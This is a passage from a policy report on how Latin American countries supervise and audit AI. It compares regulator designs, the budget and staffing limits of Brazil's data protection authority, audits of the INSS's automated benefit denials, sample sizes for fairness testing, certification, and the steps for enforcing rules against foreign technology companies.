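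- Costa Rica (adapting): a legislative committee rewrote a general bill in October 2025, producing the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la implementación de sistemas de inteligencia artificial (IA)* (2025).
- Mexico (adapting): it has 126 AI rules and proposals, second only to Brazil, and some of the proposals would amend the constitution so that Congress could pass a general law.
- Uruguay (adapting): it relies on its data protection law and on a national strategy that a 2023 statute assigned to its digital government agency.
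- Argentina (resisting): the government favours light regulation, and the Cámara de Diputados de Argentina's *Régimen jurídico aplicable para el uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) is only a proposal.
- El Salvador (resisting): it passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI, sets up a national agency for it and puts few duties on developers.

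## Who supervises AI, and with what staff, money and powers

A country with an AI law needs an office to receive complaints and impose fines. Saverino and colleagues identify three options under the EU AI Act. A government can create a dedicated AI agency, give the work to an existing body, or set up a hybrid "competence centre" that combines central expertise with sector regulators' knowledge. In Latin America, the existing body is usually the data protection authority, and the hybrid is usually a coordinator working with the regulators of banks, hospitals and other sectors.

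### Three designs on a small budget

Extending a data protection authority's remit to AI is the cheapest way to start. The authority already has investigators and a procedure for imposing fines, and much of the AI that affects individuals uses personal data. Italy's authority made this case to its government, stressing that it was independent and that choosing it would save time and money. In its bill, the government instead chose the national digital agency and the cybersecurity agency, both of which are part of the executive.

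The main objection to having data protection authorities supervise AI is that their staff may lack the skills, since data protection work seldom requires them to test how a system behaves. The same staff would also have to divide their time between AI oversight and their existing work, and a legislature can easily add a mandate without adding staff.

A new agency can hire staff for AI oversight from its first day and is clearly responsible for it. But it has to pay for a board, lawyers and an office before it reviews any systems. Spain called for its AI agency, AESIA, in a law of December 2021, approved the agency's statute in August 2023 and formed its governing council that December. This took two years even though Spain had good reason to hurry, since it held the EU Council presidency in late 2023 and wanted to finish the AI Act. A bill introduced in Ecuador in June 2024 would also create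 a national AI regulator. Ecuador needed 35 months to get its data protection authority working, and an AI agency would have to hire from a smaller pool of people.

Sector regulators know their industries, and some can suspend a licence, which a company may fear more than a fine. But each regulator needs someone who can test a model. If, for illustration, a useful testing team needs five people, six regulators with their own teams would need thirty, while a shared team of ten could probably serve them all. Two regulators can also claim the same case, or each can leave it to the other. Saverino and colleagues expect conflicting decisions and overlaps of this kind in Brazil, because European authorities have had them under the GDPR.

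On a small budget, it probably makes most sense to leave legal powers with the regulators that already have them and pay for one shared team of testers. Saverino and colleagues recommend something close to this for the larger economies, naming Brazil, Argentina and Chile. They think these countries should extend their data protection authorities and add specialised coordination. For medium-sized countries, they prefer a separate AI coordinating authority. Their advice for larger economies fits Brazil better than Chile, which has no working data protection authority to extend.

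### Brazil's national system

Brazil's general AI bill would set up a National System for AI Regulation and Governance, known as the SIA. CGI.br, the country's Internet Steering Committee, explains that the government filed its own bill, PL 6.237/2025, to avoid the constitutional defect in the Senate's text. Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, reproduced the government's bill when asking a committee of the Brazilian lawyers' institute to review it. Its 14 articles arrange the system as follows:

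- A council made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD sets national AI policy. It also approves strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and the sector regulators carry out.
- The ANPD writes binding general rules on matters such as impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents. It is also the "residual" regulator, with full powers over any activity that has no regulator of its own.
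- Sector regulators write specific rules, inspect and impose sanctions in their own fields. The executive decides by a later act which regulators belong to the system.
- Two committees give advice, one with members from civil society and industry and the other with independent experts.

Under this arrangement, the central bank would probably supervise a bank's fraud-detection model, and the ANPD would probably supervise a landlord's tenant-screening software. The ANPD would decide what an impact assessment has to contain, and the central bank would check the one the bank submitted. The ANPD would also publish a list of high-risk uses showing which regulator handles each. That list could be one of the most useful parts of the system, because citizens would otherwise have to work out where to complain.

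The bill would give regulators broad powers to order audits of high-risk AI, demand impact assessments, move systems into a higher or lower risk class, and take anonymous complaints. However, it expressly allows only Cade, the competition authority, to order access to training, validation and test data, and only when Cade is looking into concrete signs of anti-competitive conduct. The ANPD can ask public bodies about the training data of their high-risk systems, but the article that gives it this power lets it respond only with recommendations and technical notes.

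Three features of the bill could make supervision weaker than it looks. The first is the ministers' council, which would approve the guidelines the ANPD works under. Fixed terms protect ANPD directors from dismissal over an unwelcome decision, but if the government wanted to expand face recognition in policing, the council could write guidelines that made the ANPD's objections harder to act on.

The second problem is that the bill provides no remedy when a sector regulator does nothing. The ANPD's full powers cover only activities that have no regulator, so they don't apply when a regulator exists but fails to act. The agency can open a joint investigation with a sector regulator when there is a well-founded suspicion of a breach, but the bill does not let it take over the case.

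The third is money. The bill creates no posts and no budget line. Its explanatory note presents the reliance on existing sector authorities as an advantage, and it is a sensible way to save money where a regulator already has spare technical staff. The bill also provides no shared testing team. The closest provision allows federal bodies to support infrastructure for evaluating AI safety.

The government's bill would have little effect without the general bill, which contains most of the duties that these regulators would enforce. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act*, a law firm's comparison with the EU, says the Chamber will have to combine the two texts before or during its vote. The firm thinks meaningful enforcement may not begin until 2030 or later, even if the law is approved in 2026.

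#### What Brazilian regulators do already

Besides its data protection cases, the ANPD runs a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under its supervision. TozziniFreire reports that the sandbox has three participants: Metatext, which makes a security tool for AI agents; Synapse AI, which works on real-time railway management; and Prevvine, which is developing a medical assistant. The first cycle began in March 2026, and the project was due to end that December. The project's first report, in July, found that the companies and the University of São Paulo's AI centre needed to communicate better. The sandbox is a good way to train the ANPD's staff on real products, but three volunteers are unlikely to resemble the companies a regulator most needs to inspect.

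The ANPD (2025) gave AI the highest possible score for risk, severity and topicality in a technical note on its inspection priorities for 2026 and 2027. Six other topics received the same score, and a director's vote published by the ANPD (2025) approved the final list with changes. The complaints the authority had received instead concerned banks, data brokers, telephone companies, public bodies, and apartment complexes that use biometric entry systems. People who are refused a loan complain about the bank and may never learn that a model made the decision. An authority that relied on complaints would therefore miss many AI systems, which is a strong reason to keep a register of them.

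Some sector regulators have also acted. In April 2025, the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, made eight principles binding on operators that use AI, including fairness, non-discrimination and explainability. Its inspectors can cite these principles, but they have no agreed way to measure fairness in, for example, a fraud-detection system. The doctors' council has gone further by setting concrete duties for hospitals and clinics that develop or hire AI tools. In July 2026, the securities regulator, CVM, created a technology division that will write guidelines on the use of advanced computing tools.

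### Peru's supervisor in the prime minister's office

Peru gave the lead on AI to the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (the prime minister's office). This is practical because the secretariat already deals with every ministry's computer systems, and ministries take notice of instructions from the prime minister's office. Saverino and colleagues think Peru's centralised model could work for countries with strong leadership on digital government.

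The arrangement causes the most trouble in the public sector, where the Peruvian rules are strictest. Suppose the interior ministry deploys live face recognition and relies on one of the decree's exceptions. The secretariat that judges whether the exception applies answers to the prime minister, who sits in cabinet with the interior minister. Its officials may well be competent and honest, but a finding against the police would embarrass their employer. The secretariat also promotes the government's use of AI, so a critical finding could count against its own programme.

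The same design exists in Europe. In Spain, all but one of the members of AESIA's governing council have ties to a ministry, and the agency's president is the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. Spain at least has a data protection authority outside this structure, whereas Peru's belongs to the justice ministry. Peruvians who doubt that the executive will police itself have to turn to the courts or the ombudsman, neither of which has a team that tests AI.

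The secretariat's lack of power over private companies is a separate problem. Bill 7033, introduced in Peru's Congress, would allow it to investigate and audit AI systems, keep a public registry, receive complaints and stop the use of systems that break the law. These powers would make the other problem worse, because a government office could then shut down a private company's product. Publishing every decision with its reasons and giving the head of the office a fixed term would reduce that risk at almost no cost.

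### What remains of Chile's supervisor

Chilean legislators have proposed three different supervisors in under four years. Members of Congress introduced a bill in April 2023 that would have created a National AI Commission and required its authorisation before anybody developed, sold or used any AI system. A school using a spelling tool would have gone through the same approval procedure as a hospital using a diagnostic one. The commission would have received more applications than it could handle, so it is unsurprising that the government proposed an alternative a year later.

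The 2024 bill made the new data protection agency the supervisor and gave a technical council an advisory role. The government argued that every AI system depends on data, which is true but doesn't make the agency competent to judge all of them. Saverino and colleagues point out that the agency does not specialise in product safety or in assessing AI systems. The technical council was the body most likely to supply that knowledge, but the deputies later removed it from the bill.

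The current government's substitute text would leave sanctions to sector and general laws instead. If Congress accepts it, Chile will move from the first design to the third, with the consumer agency, labour inspectors and financial and health regulators each applying their own rules. The data protection agency will still oversee many uses of AI under its own law, which Congress has postponed until October 2027.

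This could work for a chatbot that misleads customers, which the consumer agency already knows how to handle. It would work less well for software that a private landlord or a sports club uses to screen applicants, if no regulator clearly has jurisdiction. Brazil's residual regulator is meant for such cases, and Chilean senators could add one by amendment without restoring the risk categories that the government dislikes. They could also ask who will employ the technical staff, which neither design specifies yet.

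### The ANPD's staff and money

Brazil is the region's best test of the first design because its authority, the ANPD, has several years of figures. As the ANPD's president, Ortunho Junior (2025) presented them to the Chamber of Deputies in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 | 77 | 121 | 141 | 157 |
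| Budget (R$ million) | | 38.1 | 36.8 | 23.9 | 14.0 |

The ANPD's staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while its budget fell by 63%. In September 2025 it had 218 people, including contractors and interns. The 2025 budget figure covers discretionary spending, and Ortunho Junior's breakdown of the ANPD's commitments lists IT, premises and contractors among the main items. For 2026 the authority expected to need R$24.7 million to maintain operations and R$39 million to expand as planned, but its allocation was about R$15.6 million. With a shortfall like that, a regulator can have inspectors and still lack the computing power or outside experts to test AI systems.

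The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, had the smallest discretionary budget in 2025 of the twelve Brazilian regulatory agencies that Ortunho Junior compared. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, had R$280 million, twenty times the ANPD's budget. Ancine, the film agency, had three times the ANPD's budget.

ANPD is adding staff, though many of the new posts are temporary. Its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) describes a selection process for 213 staff on contracts of up to five years, and a new career with 200 permanent posts, which the authority has to fill by public examination. ANPD scheduled ten days of technical training in Brasília for the temporary recruits in April 2026. Those who started then will have to leave by 2031, so the authority could lose its most experienced AI staff at about the time Brazil would issue its first AI sanction, if it repeated its data protection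 timetable.

The new staff also have other work. In September 2025, on the same day it created the permanent posts, the government put the ANPD in charge of a law protecting children online, with rules on age checks, video games and advertising. The ANPD also became a full regulatory agency then, attached to the justice ministry but with its own decision-making powers. Its directors now serve five years instead of four. The annual report lists four directors for the five seats, after one term ended in November 2025. The ANPD ombudsman's *Relatório de Gestão da Ouvidoria* describes a year of reduced staff and growing demand.

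Between 2021 and December 2025 the ANPD concluded 27 inspections, had 55 under way and imposed six sanctions. These totals cover all of data protection and do not show how many cases involved AI.

The gap between Brazil's ANPD and European regulators is smaller than the ANPD's budget suggests. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has roughly 300 staff for a population about a third of Brazil's. The ANPD could have more staff in total if it fills its new posts. Unlike the ANPD, which has legal powers but few engineers, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, all working on AI, and no power to impose fines.

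Total headcount would be misleading for Colombia because its data protection authority is one branch of the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which also polices competition and consumer protection. For both the SIC and Peru's authorities, the relevant figure is the number of staff who can test an AI system. If a government published that figure every year, its legislators would learn more about readiness than they do from a national strategy.

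### How many systems could the ANPD review?

A simple formula turns staff numbers into an estimate of supervision:

coverage = (inspectors × reviews per inspector per year) ÷ systems in scope

The result is the share of AI systems that a regulator could review in a year. Only some of the inputs for Brazil are known, so the rest have to be assumptions:

- **Staff.** The ANPD had 157 people in 2025. Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, put its potential size in 2026 at more than 400, so the larger case uses 400.
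- **AI inspectors.** Ortunho Junior's figures do not separate inspectors from other staff. The calculation assumes that one employee in five is an inspector and that one inspector in four works on AI. That gives 8 AI inspectors now and 20 in the larger case.
- **Reviews.** The main assumption is four reviews per inspector a year. The ANPD's past pace is slower. It concluded 27 inspections in about five years with an average staff of 109, and if one in five were inspectors, each finished about a quarter of an inspection a year.
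- **Systems.** A speaker's summary published by the Câmara dos Deputados counts 117 AI systems in use at 42 public bodies. This is a low figure for the systems in scope, because it leaves out every private company. The other two totals, 2,000 and 10,000, are assumptions.

| Scenario | Reviews a year | 117 systems | 2,000 systems | 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 AI inspectors at the ANPD's past pace | 2 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
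| 8 AI inspectors, four reviews each | 32 | 27% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20 AI inspectors, four reviews each | 80 | 68% | 4% | 0.8% |
| All 80 inspectors on AI, ten quick document checks each | 800 | Every system, several times | 40% | 8% |

Raising the pace of reviews increases coverage more than hiring does. Growing from 157 to 400 staff multiplies coverage by 2.5, whereas going from the ANPD's past pace to four reviews a year multiplies it by 16. The number of systems in scope has the largest effect, and it depends on how legislators define high-risk AI. A longer list of high-risk uses formally protects more people but lowers the chance that anybody checks a given system.

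Reviewing 2,000 systems once every three years would take about 167 inspectors, each doing four reviews a year, which is more than the ANPD's entire staff in 2025. In the second scenario, a company faces a 1.6% chance of review each year. Because the bill caps fines at R$50 million per infringement, the company's expected fine would be only R$800,000 a year even if every review found a breach and ended in the maximum fine, so a large bank might reasonably put off complying.

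The estimate is rough, and some of its simplifications understate Brazil's likely capacity to supervise AI. The formula leaves out inspectors at the sector regulators, which would share the work under the SIA. One inspection can also cover many organisations, as when the ANPD checked whether 20 large data controllers had a data protection officer. The ANPD's past pace includes its first years, when it was still writing procedures. A regulator also does not need to inspect everything if it picks its cases well and publishes the results, so that other companies correct the same fault.

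Other simplifications make the formula overstate capacity. Four reviews a year leaves about three months for each, which is enough to read a technical file and question the people who wrote it, but may not be enough to test a model properly, particularly if the company contests access. The formula also counts a careless review the same as a good one.

For a government with a fixed budget, the cheapest improvements are therefore changes to law and procedure. A register would replace estimates of the number of AI systems with a count. A standard format for impact assessments would shorten each review. Choosing companies at random would give each one some chance of inspection, even if its customers never complain. Outside auditors could increase the number of reviews, though the authority's staff would still have to check their work.

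### What the indices measure

International rankings are a quicker way to compare institutions, but they mostly measure things other than staff, money and powers. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries out of 100 on how their governments manage AI. Researchers in each country answered questionnaires on government frameworks and initiatives, civil society activity and harmful uses of AI by the state. The average score was about 35, with 55 for developed countries and 27 for developing ones.

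Government AI policy makes up 60% of the score, civil society engagement 10%, and "enabling conditions" the remaining 30%. The enabling conditions come from other datasets and include the rule of law, the gender gap in mobile internet use and the share of low-carbon energy. Low-carbon energy alone is worth up to three of the index's 100 points, so a country with many hydroelectric dams has an advantage over one that burns coal, regardless of what its regulators do.

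For the policy questions, researchers recorded whether a framework has an implementing body, a budget and a system for monitoring results. But an authority can meet these criteria without ever having opened a case. The index also counts training courses and workshops as implementation. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had put one into practice this way, and only 28 had an independent oversight body.

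Brazil gets special praise for having both policies and evidence of implementation where many countries have neither. On labour protection, the evidence is a working group at the labour ministry and a public hearing on AI and jobs, which are reasonable steps but don't involve inspecting employers' software.

Adams and colleagues single out Peru's decree for its binding protection across several areas. Their data end on 30 September 2025, three weeks after Peru published the decree and almost four months before it came into force. Because enforcement had not begun, they could assess only the text, which is broader than most.

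The index also deducts points from countries where researchers found credible evidence that the government uses AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights. The 35 countries that lost points include Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more transparent countries may be at a disadvantage, because journalists and civil society groups there can find such cases. A government that keeps its surveillance secret may avoid the deduction. Good supervision could therefore lower a country's score, at least at first, by exposing these uses of AI.

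Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean produce the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA). It combines governance, including national strategies and regulation, with computing infrastructure, talent, research and adoption. A country can score well because its universities publish a lot and its companies use AI. Chile ranked first in the 2024 edition, months before it published the law that creates its data protection agency.

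## Who can audit an AI system

Latin American regulators have too few inspectors to audit many AI systems themselves, so they will need help from audit courts, certifiers, universities, campaign groups and companies' own auditors. How much each can help depends on the kind of audit.

The term "AI audit" can cover both checking that a hospital has filed its impact assessment and running the hospital's triage model on ten thousand patient records. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) uses "audit" only for formal evaluations of AI models. That definition would exclude most of what government auditors in Latin America do, including some of their most useful work.

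### Checking documents, testing from outside and testing with the developer

To check documents, an auditor lists what the law requires, obtains the files and compares the two. A careful auditor also picks a few claims, such as a stated error rate, and asks for the records behind them. This work takes legal training and some knowledge of software, but does not require running the system. Data protection authorities, audit courts and accounting firms can do it now.

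Chile's Transparency Council (Consejo para la Transparencia), which oversees access to public information, has taken a step toward such checks. In 2024 it adopted a guide that asks public bodies to publish every month which automated decision systems they use, in which services, for what purpose and with what kinds of data, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia lanza guía para fortalecer la transparencia* (2025). Systems already in use include one that assigns school places and one that makes predictions about medical leave. The Council's inspection unit followed up with *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026). Such inspections can show that a ministry has not disclosed a system, but not whether the system works. Adams and colleagues found that fewer than one country in five requires its government even to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

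An outside auditor can test a deployed AI system without seeing its internals or getting the developer's consent. The auditor decides what would count as a fault, submits many pairs of inputs that differ in one respect (such as two CVs identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other), and compares the results. Universities, journalists and consumer groups could already test a public chatbot this way. A bank's credit model is much harder to test, because each trial needs an identity with a credit history, and inventing applicants may be illegal.

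Police face recognition is even harder to audit, since outsiders cannot submit photographs to it. For the cameras that search São Paulo for wanted people, the public depends largely on the city's own disclosures, which are useful but not independent. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*, which covers the six months to May 2025, counts the people whom police stopped and those they took to a station and released after a faulty match. It also lists a stricter similarity threshold among the corrections. The city published a second edition for the following six months, with a data protection impact report attached.

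When a developer cooperates with a test, it first negotiates with the auditor over which version will be tested, whether its safeguards will be on, how much computing time is available and what the auditor may publish. The auditor then measures performance on data that resemble local conditions, looks inside the model or its training data for the cause of any fault, and repeats the test after a correction. This work requires machine-learning engineers, and few public bodies in the region employ them. The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that developers of proprietary models give outside auditors access voluntarily. Frontier models are the hardest case, but a national authority can order the developer of a bank's own model or a state company's software to cooperate.

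| | Document check | Outside test | Test with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Files and records | The interface that users see | The model, its data and its engineers |
| Skills | Law and auditing | Statistics, programming and knowledge of the field | The same, plus machine-learning engineering |
| What it can reveal | Missing files and unsupported claims | Wrong or unequal results | The causes of those results |
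| Who can do it in the region now | Regulators, audit courts, accounting firms | Universities, some audit courts and civil society groups | Probably a few universities and large companies |

### Audit courts

Supreme audit institutions check how governments spend public money. They are independent of the ministries they examine and can demand records, so they are better placed than most regulators to audit public-sector AI.

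Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) surveyed AI use in federal bodies in *Acórdão 1139/2022* (2022). That decision led the court's specialised IT audit unit to review the national AI strategy, including the risks that AI legislation could pose to it (TCU, 2024). A TCU plan provides for the court's own method of auditing AI applications and algorithms, and for periodic reviews of how maturely federal bodies use them. The court's main limit is jurisdiction, since it can question a federal agency about its software but not a private employer about a tool that rejects job applicants.

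Chile's Contraloría has a comparable mandate. Its audit rules in the Diario Oficial (2021) provide for audits of public services and instructions to correct the problems auditors find. It also has some experience using AI. Its Jarvis tool looks for anomalies in officials' asset declarations, according to the newspaper Semanario Local. That experience helps, but finding out why another agency's system makes mistakes takes different skills from flagging suspicious declarations.

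A discussion paper by the regional body, OLACEFS (2024), also covers how audit institutions can use AI in their own work. It recommends that auditors, AI specialists and developers collaborate. Audits of AI would need the same mix of people.

### Four audits of Brazil's benefit decisions

Some of the best audit evidence in the region comes from Brazil's social security institute, the INSS. It has decided some claims automatically since 2017, and its target for 2025 was to complete 55% of all claims this way. The software uses the applicant's answers, the type of documents attached and government records to match each claim to a "scenario" with a fixed response, such as denying the claim or asking for more documents. Machine learning helps identify groups of claims that suit automation, but the responses follow rules that officials set in advance. The system is therefore simpler than most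 of what people call AI and should be easier to audit.

The Comptroller General (CGU), the federal executive's own control body, was the first to audit the INSS's automated benefit decisions, in its *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023). Its auditors analysed decisions from 2021 and 2022, studied the ten most common scenarios and the 110 rules for sorting claims, and tried out applications in the public app. Automatic denials had risen from 204,275 to 869,558 in a year, while automatic grants rose by only 59%. The auditors warned that some rules could deny people who were entitled to a benefit, and recommended a formal process for writing, approving and monitoring scenarios. They did not assess the machine-learning tool because the INSS had only begun to introduce it.

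According to the news agency Folhapress, the TCU's auditors then found errors in 10.94% of the automatic denials they examined from January to May 2024, and in 13.2% of the denials by staff in 2023. Staff receive the claims with complicated documents, so the lower rate for automatic denials doesn't show that the software decides better than people. The INSS replied that its own quality reviews find about 92% of its decisions correct. Though the court is a large audit institution, it left out incapacity and welfare benefits, among others, for lack of staff and time. It gave the INSS 180 days to stop making decisions that leave no record in its task system, according to Imenes (2025) in the newspaper *Correio da Manhã*.

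INSS's *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026) reports an internal audit of automatic denials for six benefits. The INSS automatically denied 280,231 claims for these benefits in the first half of 2025. If the error rate for automatic denials had stayed the same, it would have wrongly turned away about 30,700 people. The auditors drew 297 automatic denials from that half-year, 261 of them for ordinary social security benefits, and compared the applicants' answers with their attachments and with the national register of contributions.

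In 110 of the 261 cases (42%), the software denied the claim because of answers that conflicted with the other evidence. That does not prove that all 110 applicants were entitled to what they claimed, but it shows that the software was deciding on bad information. Many of the errors came from the form. One person applied for a survivor's pension on behalf of an 11-year-old. The form asked "you" about your relationship to the dead person and whether you had a disability, so the representative answered for themselves, and the software denied the claim. In another case, someone answered that a one-year-old was legally emancipated.

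To find this, the auditors needed people who knew the pension rules and access to complete case files, but no machine-learning engineers. Some governments in the region could probably do the same with existing staff, if the agency they audit keeps such files.

The INSS had kept the case files but no description of its own rules. Its internal auditors found 623 scenarios in a database, 536 of them active, each recorded only by a code and a name. The responsible department had no report describing them all. The software had also decided 563 claims for a pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome, denying 541, although the ordinance on automation did not cover that benefit. The CGU had recommended a formal process for scenarios more than two years earlier, so an audit recommendation without a deadline or a penalty may achieve little.

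In June 2026, the TCU examined automatic benefit grants and found that the software counts only the contribution records it classifies as valid. It ignores those with unresolved problems without giving the applicant a chance to correct them, so people may receive a smaller pension than they are due and never know it. The court gave the INSS up to 180 days, until about December 2026, to pay the undisputed amount and tell applicants what could raise it, according to JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026).

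### The data a fairness test needs

The findings above do not show whether the software treats some groups worse than others. Testing for that requires a larger sample and different records.

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to flag claims as possible fraud. A false positive is an honest claimant whom the model flags. An auditor suspects that the model flags 5% of honest white claimants and 8% of honest Black claimants, and wants to know how many people to examine. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

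n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂. The value of z₁ depends on how much risk of a false alarm the auditor accepts. At 5% significance, an auditor would report a gap that does not exist in one test out of twenty, and z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real gap, which statisticians call power. At 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The calculation is then:

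n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,056

Different versions of the formula give slightly different answers, so about 1,060 honest claimants per group is a reasonable target. If 95% of claimants are honest, the auditor needs about 1,120 claimants per group to find that many.

The sample an auditor needs grows quickly as the gap between the groups' rates narrows. To tell 5% from 6%, the auditor would need about 8,200 honest people in each group. With the INSS auditors' 261 denials split into two groups of 130, an auditor could reliably detect a gap only if the rates were about as far apart as 5% and 15%. The auditor should also draw a separate sample from each group, because if Indigenous people made up 5% of claimants, a simple random sample would have to include about 22,300 people to reach 1,120 of them.

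The auditor also needs several facts about every person in the sample:

- the model's output, and the version of the model that produced it
- the information the model received at the time
- whether the person was in fact honest, which may require a full investigation
- the group the person belongs to

A law can give an auditor the right to see all these records, but some of them may not exist. The agency may never have asked claimants about race, or may have deleted old inputs to comply with data protection rules. If 40% of the files lack the claimant's race, the auditor has to draw about 1,860 files per group instead of 1,120. The larger sample would still be biased if people who leave the question blank differ from those who answer it.

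Auditors also need records of the people the system treated well. The TCU sampled denials, so its 10.94% is the share of denials that were wrong. Calculating the share of entitled applicants whom the software denied would require checking granted claims as well, which auditors could not do if the agency kept good files only on disputed cases.

The cheapest remedy is a rule on what to log and for how long, which has to apply before the system goes into use.

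### Certifiers

Companies can also pay a certifier to audit them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, and issue a certificate. The standard describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. A national accreditation body, such as Inmetro in Brazil, INN in Chile or Inacal in Peru, checks that certifiers are competent. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management.

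Certification is mostly a document check. A bank could have excellent procedures and a valid certificate while its credit model treats women unfairly, because the certifier examines how the bank looks for such faults and does not necessarily test the model. Certification still helps regulators, since a certified company should be able to produce its risk assessments quickly.

No country in the region appears to have a published count of certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 or of people trained to audit AI. A government that plans to make outside audits compulsory should ask its accreditation body how many certifiers are accredited for the standard before it sets a date.

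### Universities, civil society and companies' own auditors

Universities employ many of the people in the region who can test a model, and they are usually independent of the companies they would examine. But they lack legal powers, and academics advance more by developing new methods than by repeating routine checks of hiring tools. Some research groups also depend on technology companies for money or computing. Universities are probably most useful as contractors to a regulator or audit court, which can obtain the data for them and pay for the repetitive work.

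Civil society groups are better at finding cases than at testing systems. Data Privacy Brasil, where Zanatta and Rielli work, has set up a library of documented AI harms. Nearly 30% of these directly affect people's psychological and social well-being, harms that an auditor comparing error rates would miss. A group that collects complaints can also tell an authority which of several thousand systems to examine first, though complaints cover only the harms that people know AI caused.

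A company's own auditors have the best access but also the most obvious conflict of interest. The INSS report is encouraging because internal auditors criticised their own institution bluntly and in public. Internal auditors at Brazil's federal prosecution service have also started to look at AI, surveying how three of its bodies govern the technology (AUDIN-MPU, 2025). Private companies seldom have to publish such work. Regulators could still get much of the benefit of publication if they had the right to read internal audit reports and if companies faced a penalty for altering them.

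### What Brazil's bill asks for

PL 2338/2023 relies mainly on companies to assess their own AI systems. Before a system goes on the market, its developer or deployer may carry out a short preliminary self-assessment of its risk. High-risk systems must undergo an algorithmic impact assessment. According to Zanatta and Rielli, this assessment must cover the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work.

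Companies may choose their own assessment method. They must publish the conclusions but can withhold trade secrets. A later regulation will decide when they have to share the assessment with a sector authority. A company can ask others in the supply chain for the information it needs, again subject to trade secrecy. A clinic whose diagnostic tool runs on a foreign model might therefore never see the developer's test results.

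Regulators may order audits of high-risk systems, but the bill sets few requirements for reporting on them. Staufer and colleagues checked whether 21 governance frameworks require or recommend that auditors report nine items that would help a reader judge an audit. The items are the reasons for the chosen method, its assumptions, its limits, who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The EU's framework includes all nine, while the Brazilian bill and South Korea's AI law include none.

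The result is less damning than it looks. The scoring was a simple yes or no and covered reporting, so a framework could require strict assessments and still score zero. Staufer and colleagues cite the bill with a date of December 2023, a year before the Senate approved its text. They scored the EU on both the Act and a draft of its Code of Practice, whereas the Brazilian bill leaves such detail to later rules by the ANPD. The ANPD could close most of the gap by requiring a one-page statement of the nine items with every audit and impact assessment.

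Requiring auditors to disclose their access, resources and conflicts of interest would be worth the trouble, because they often omit this information when nobody asks for it. Staufer and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, including some by leading developers and government institutes. Only seven described the auditors' access or resources, and only three gave any details of selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. None stated when its results would go out of date. Without details of access and resources, a regulator could not tell whether the testers had a month with the full model or two days with its public interface.

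### When no qualified assessor exists

A legislature can require assessments before anyone in the country is able to do them. Companies then usually assess themselves, hire foreign assessors, or wait for the deadline to be postponed.

Self-assessment, the usual method in both the EU Act and the Brazilian bill, is cheap, can begin at once, and makes companies write down things that an inspector can later check. But a company assessing its own product has a reason to be lenient, and few companies can expect an inspection.

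Foreign consultancies and certifiers could start quickly and may suit a multinational bank, but a ten-person software company would find their fees much harder to afford. Testers from abroad may also miss faults that appear only in local conditions, such as a chatbot that misunderstands Paraguayan Spanish or a face recognition system that performs badly on Andean faces. When they leave, they take their skills and often the test data with them. A regulator could reduce that loss by requiring them to work with a local university and deposit their test sets with the regulator.

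Congress or a regulator can give the duties separate start dates instead of delaying them all. The EU chose delay for its high-risk rules and Chile for its data protection law, a tempting choice because it has no immediate drawbacks. Logging, registration and self-assessment need few outside experts and could begin with the law. Compulsory outside audits could wait until the accreditation body has approved a set number of assessors. If there were still too few by a final date, the regulator would have to explain why to Congress. Until the audits begin, the few people who can test a model could check a sample of the self-assessments.

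## Enforcing rules against foreign technology companies

When an auditor finds a fault in an AI system, an authority has to make the company correct it. A Brazilian bank that ignored an order to do so would risk its licence, but a company with its engineers, servers and most of its money in California is harder to compel. Latin American authorities have still forced several foreign technology companies to make changes since 2024 without an AI law, relying mostly on data protection law and, in one dispute, on the powers of a supreme court.

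### Six steps and where they fail

A case against a foreign company can involve up to six steps, and the company can resist at each one.

1. Legal reach. The law has to apply to a company abroad, usually because it serves people in the country or handles their data. If the law covers only companies domiciled there, the case ends at this point.
2. Somebody to serve. The authority needs a subsidiary or representative who can receive its orders. The subsidiary may reply that it has no control over the product, or the parent company may close it.
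3. A demand for information. The company can answer late, or make claims that nobody outside can verify.
4. An interim order, which stops the conduct while the investigation continues. It works only if the authority can tell whether the company has obeyed, and a court may overturn it.
5. A daily fine. It has to cost the company more than obeying would, and the state needs local assets from which to collect it.
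6. Suspension or blocking. The state can close premises or tell internet providers to block a service. Blocking also hurts the people who use the service, and the company may find a way round it.

Authorities don't have to follow this order. Brazil's ANPD began its best-known AI case with an interim order.

### Meta's training data

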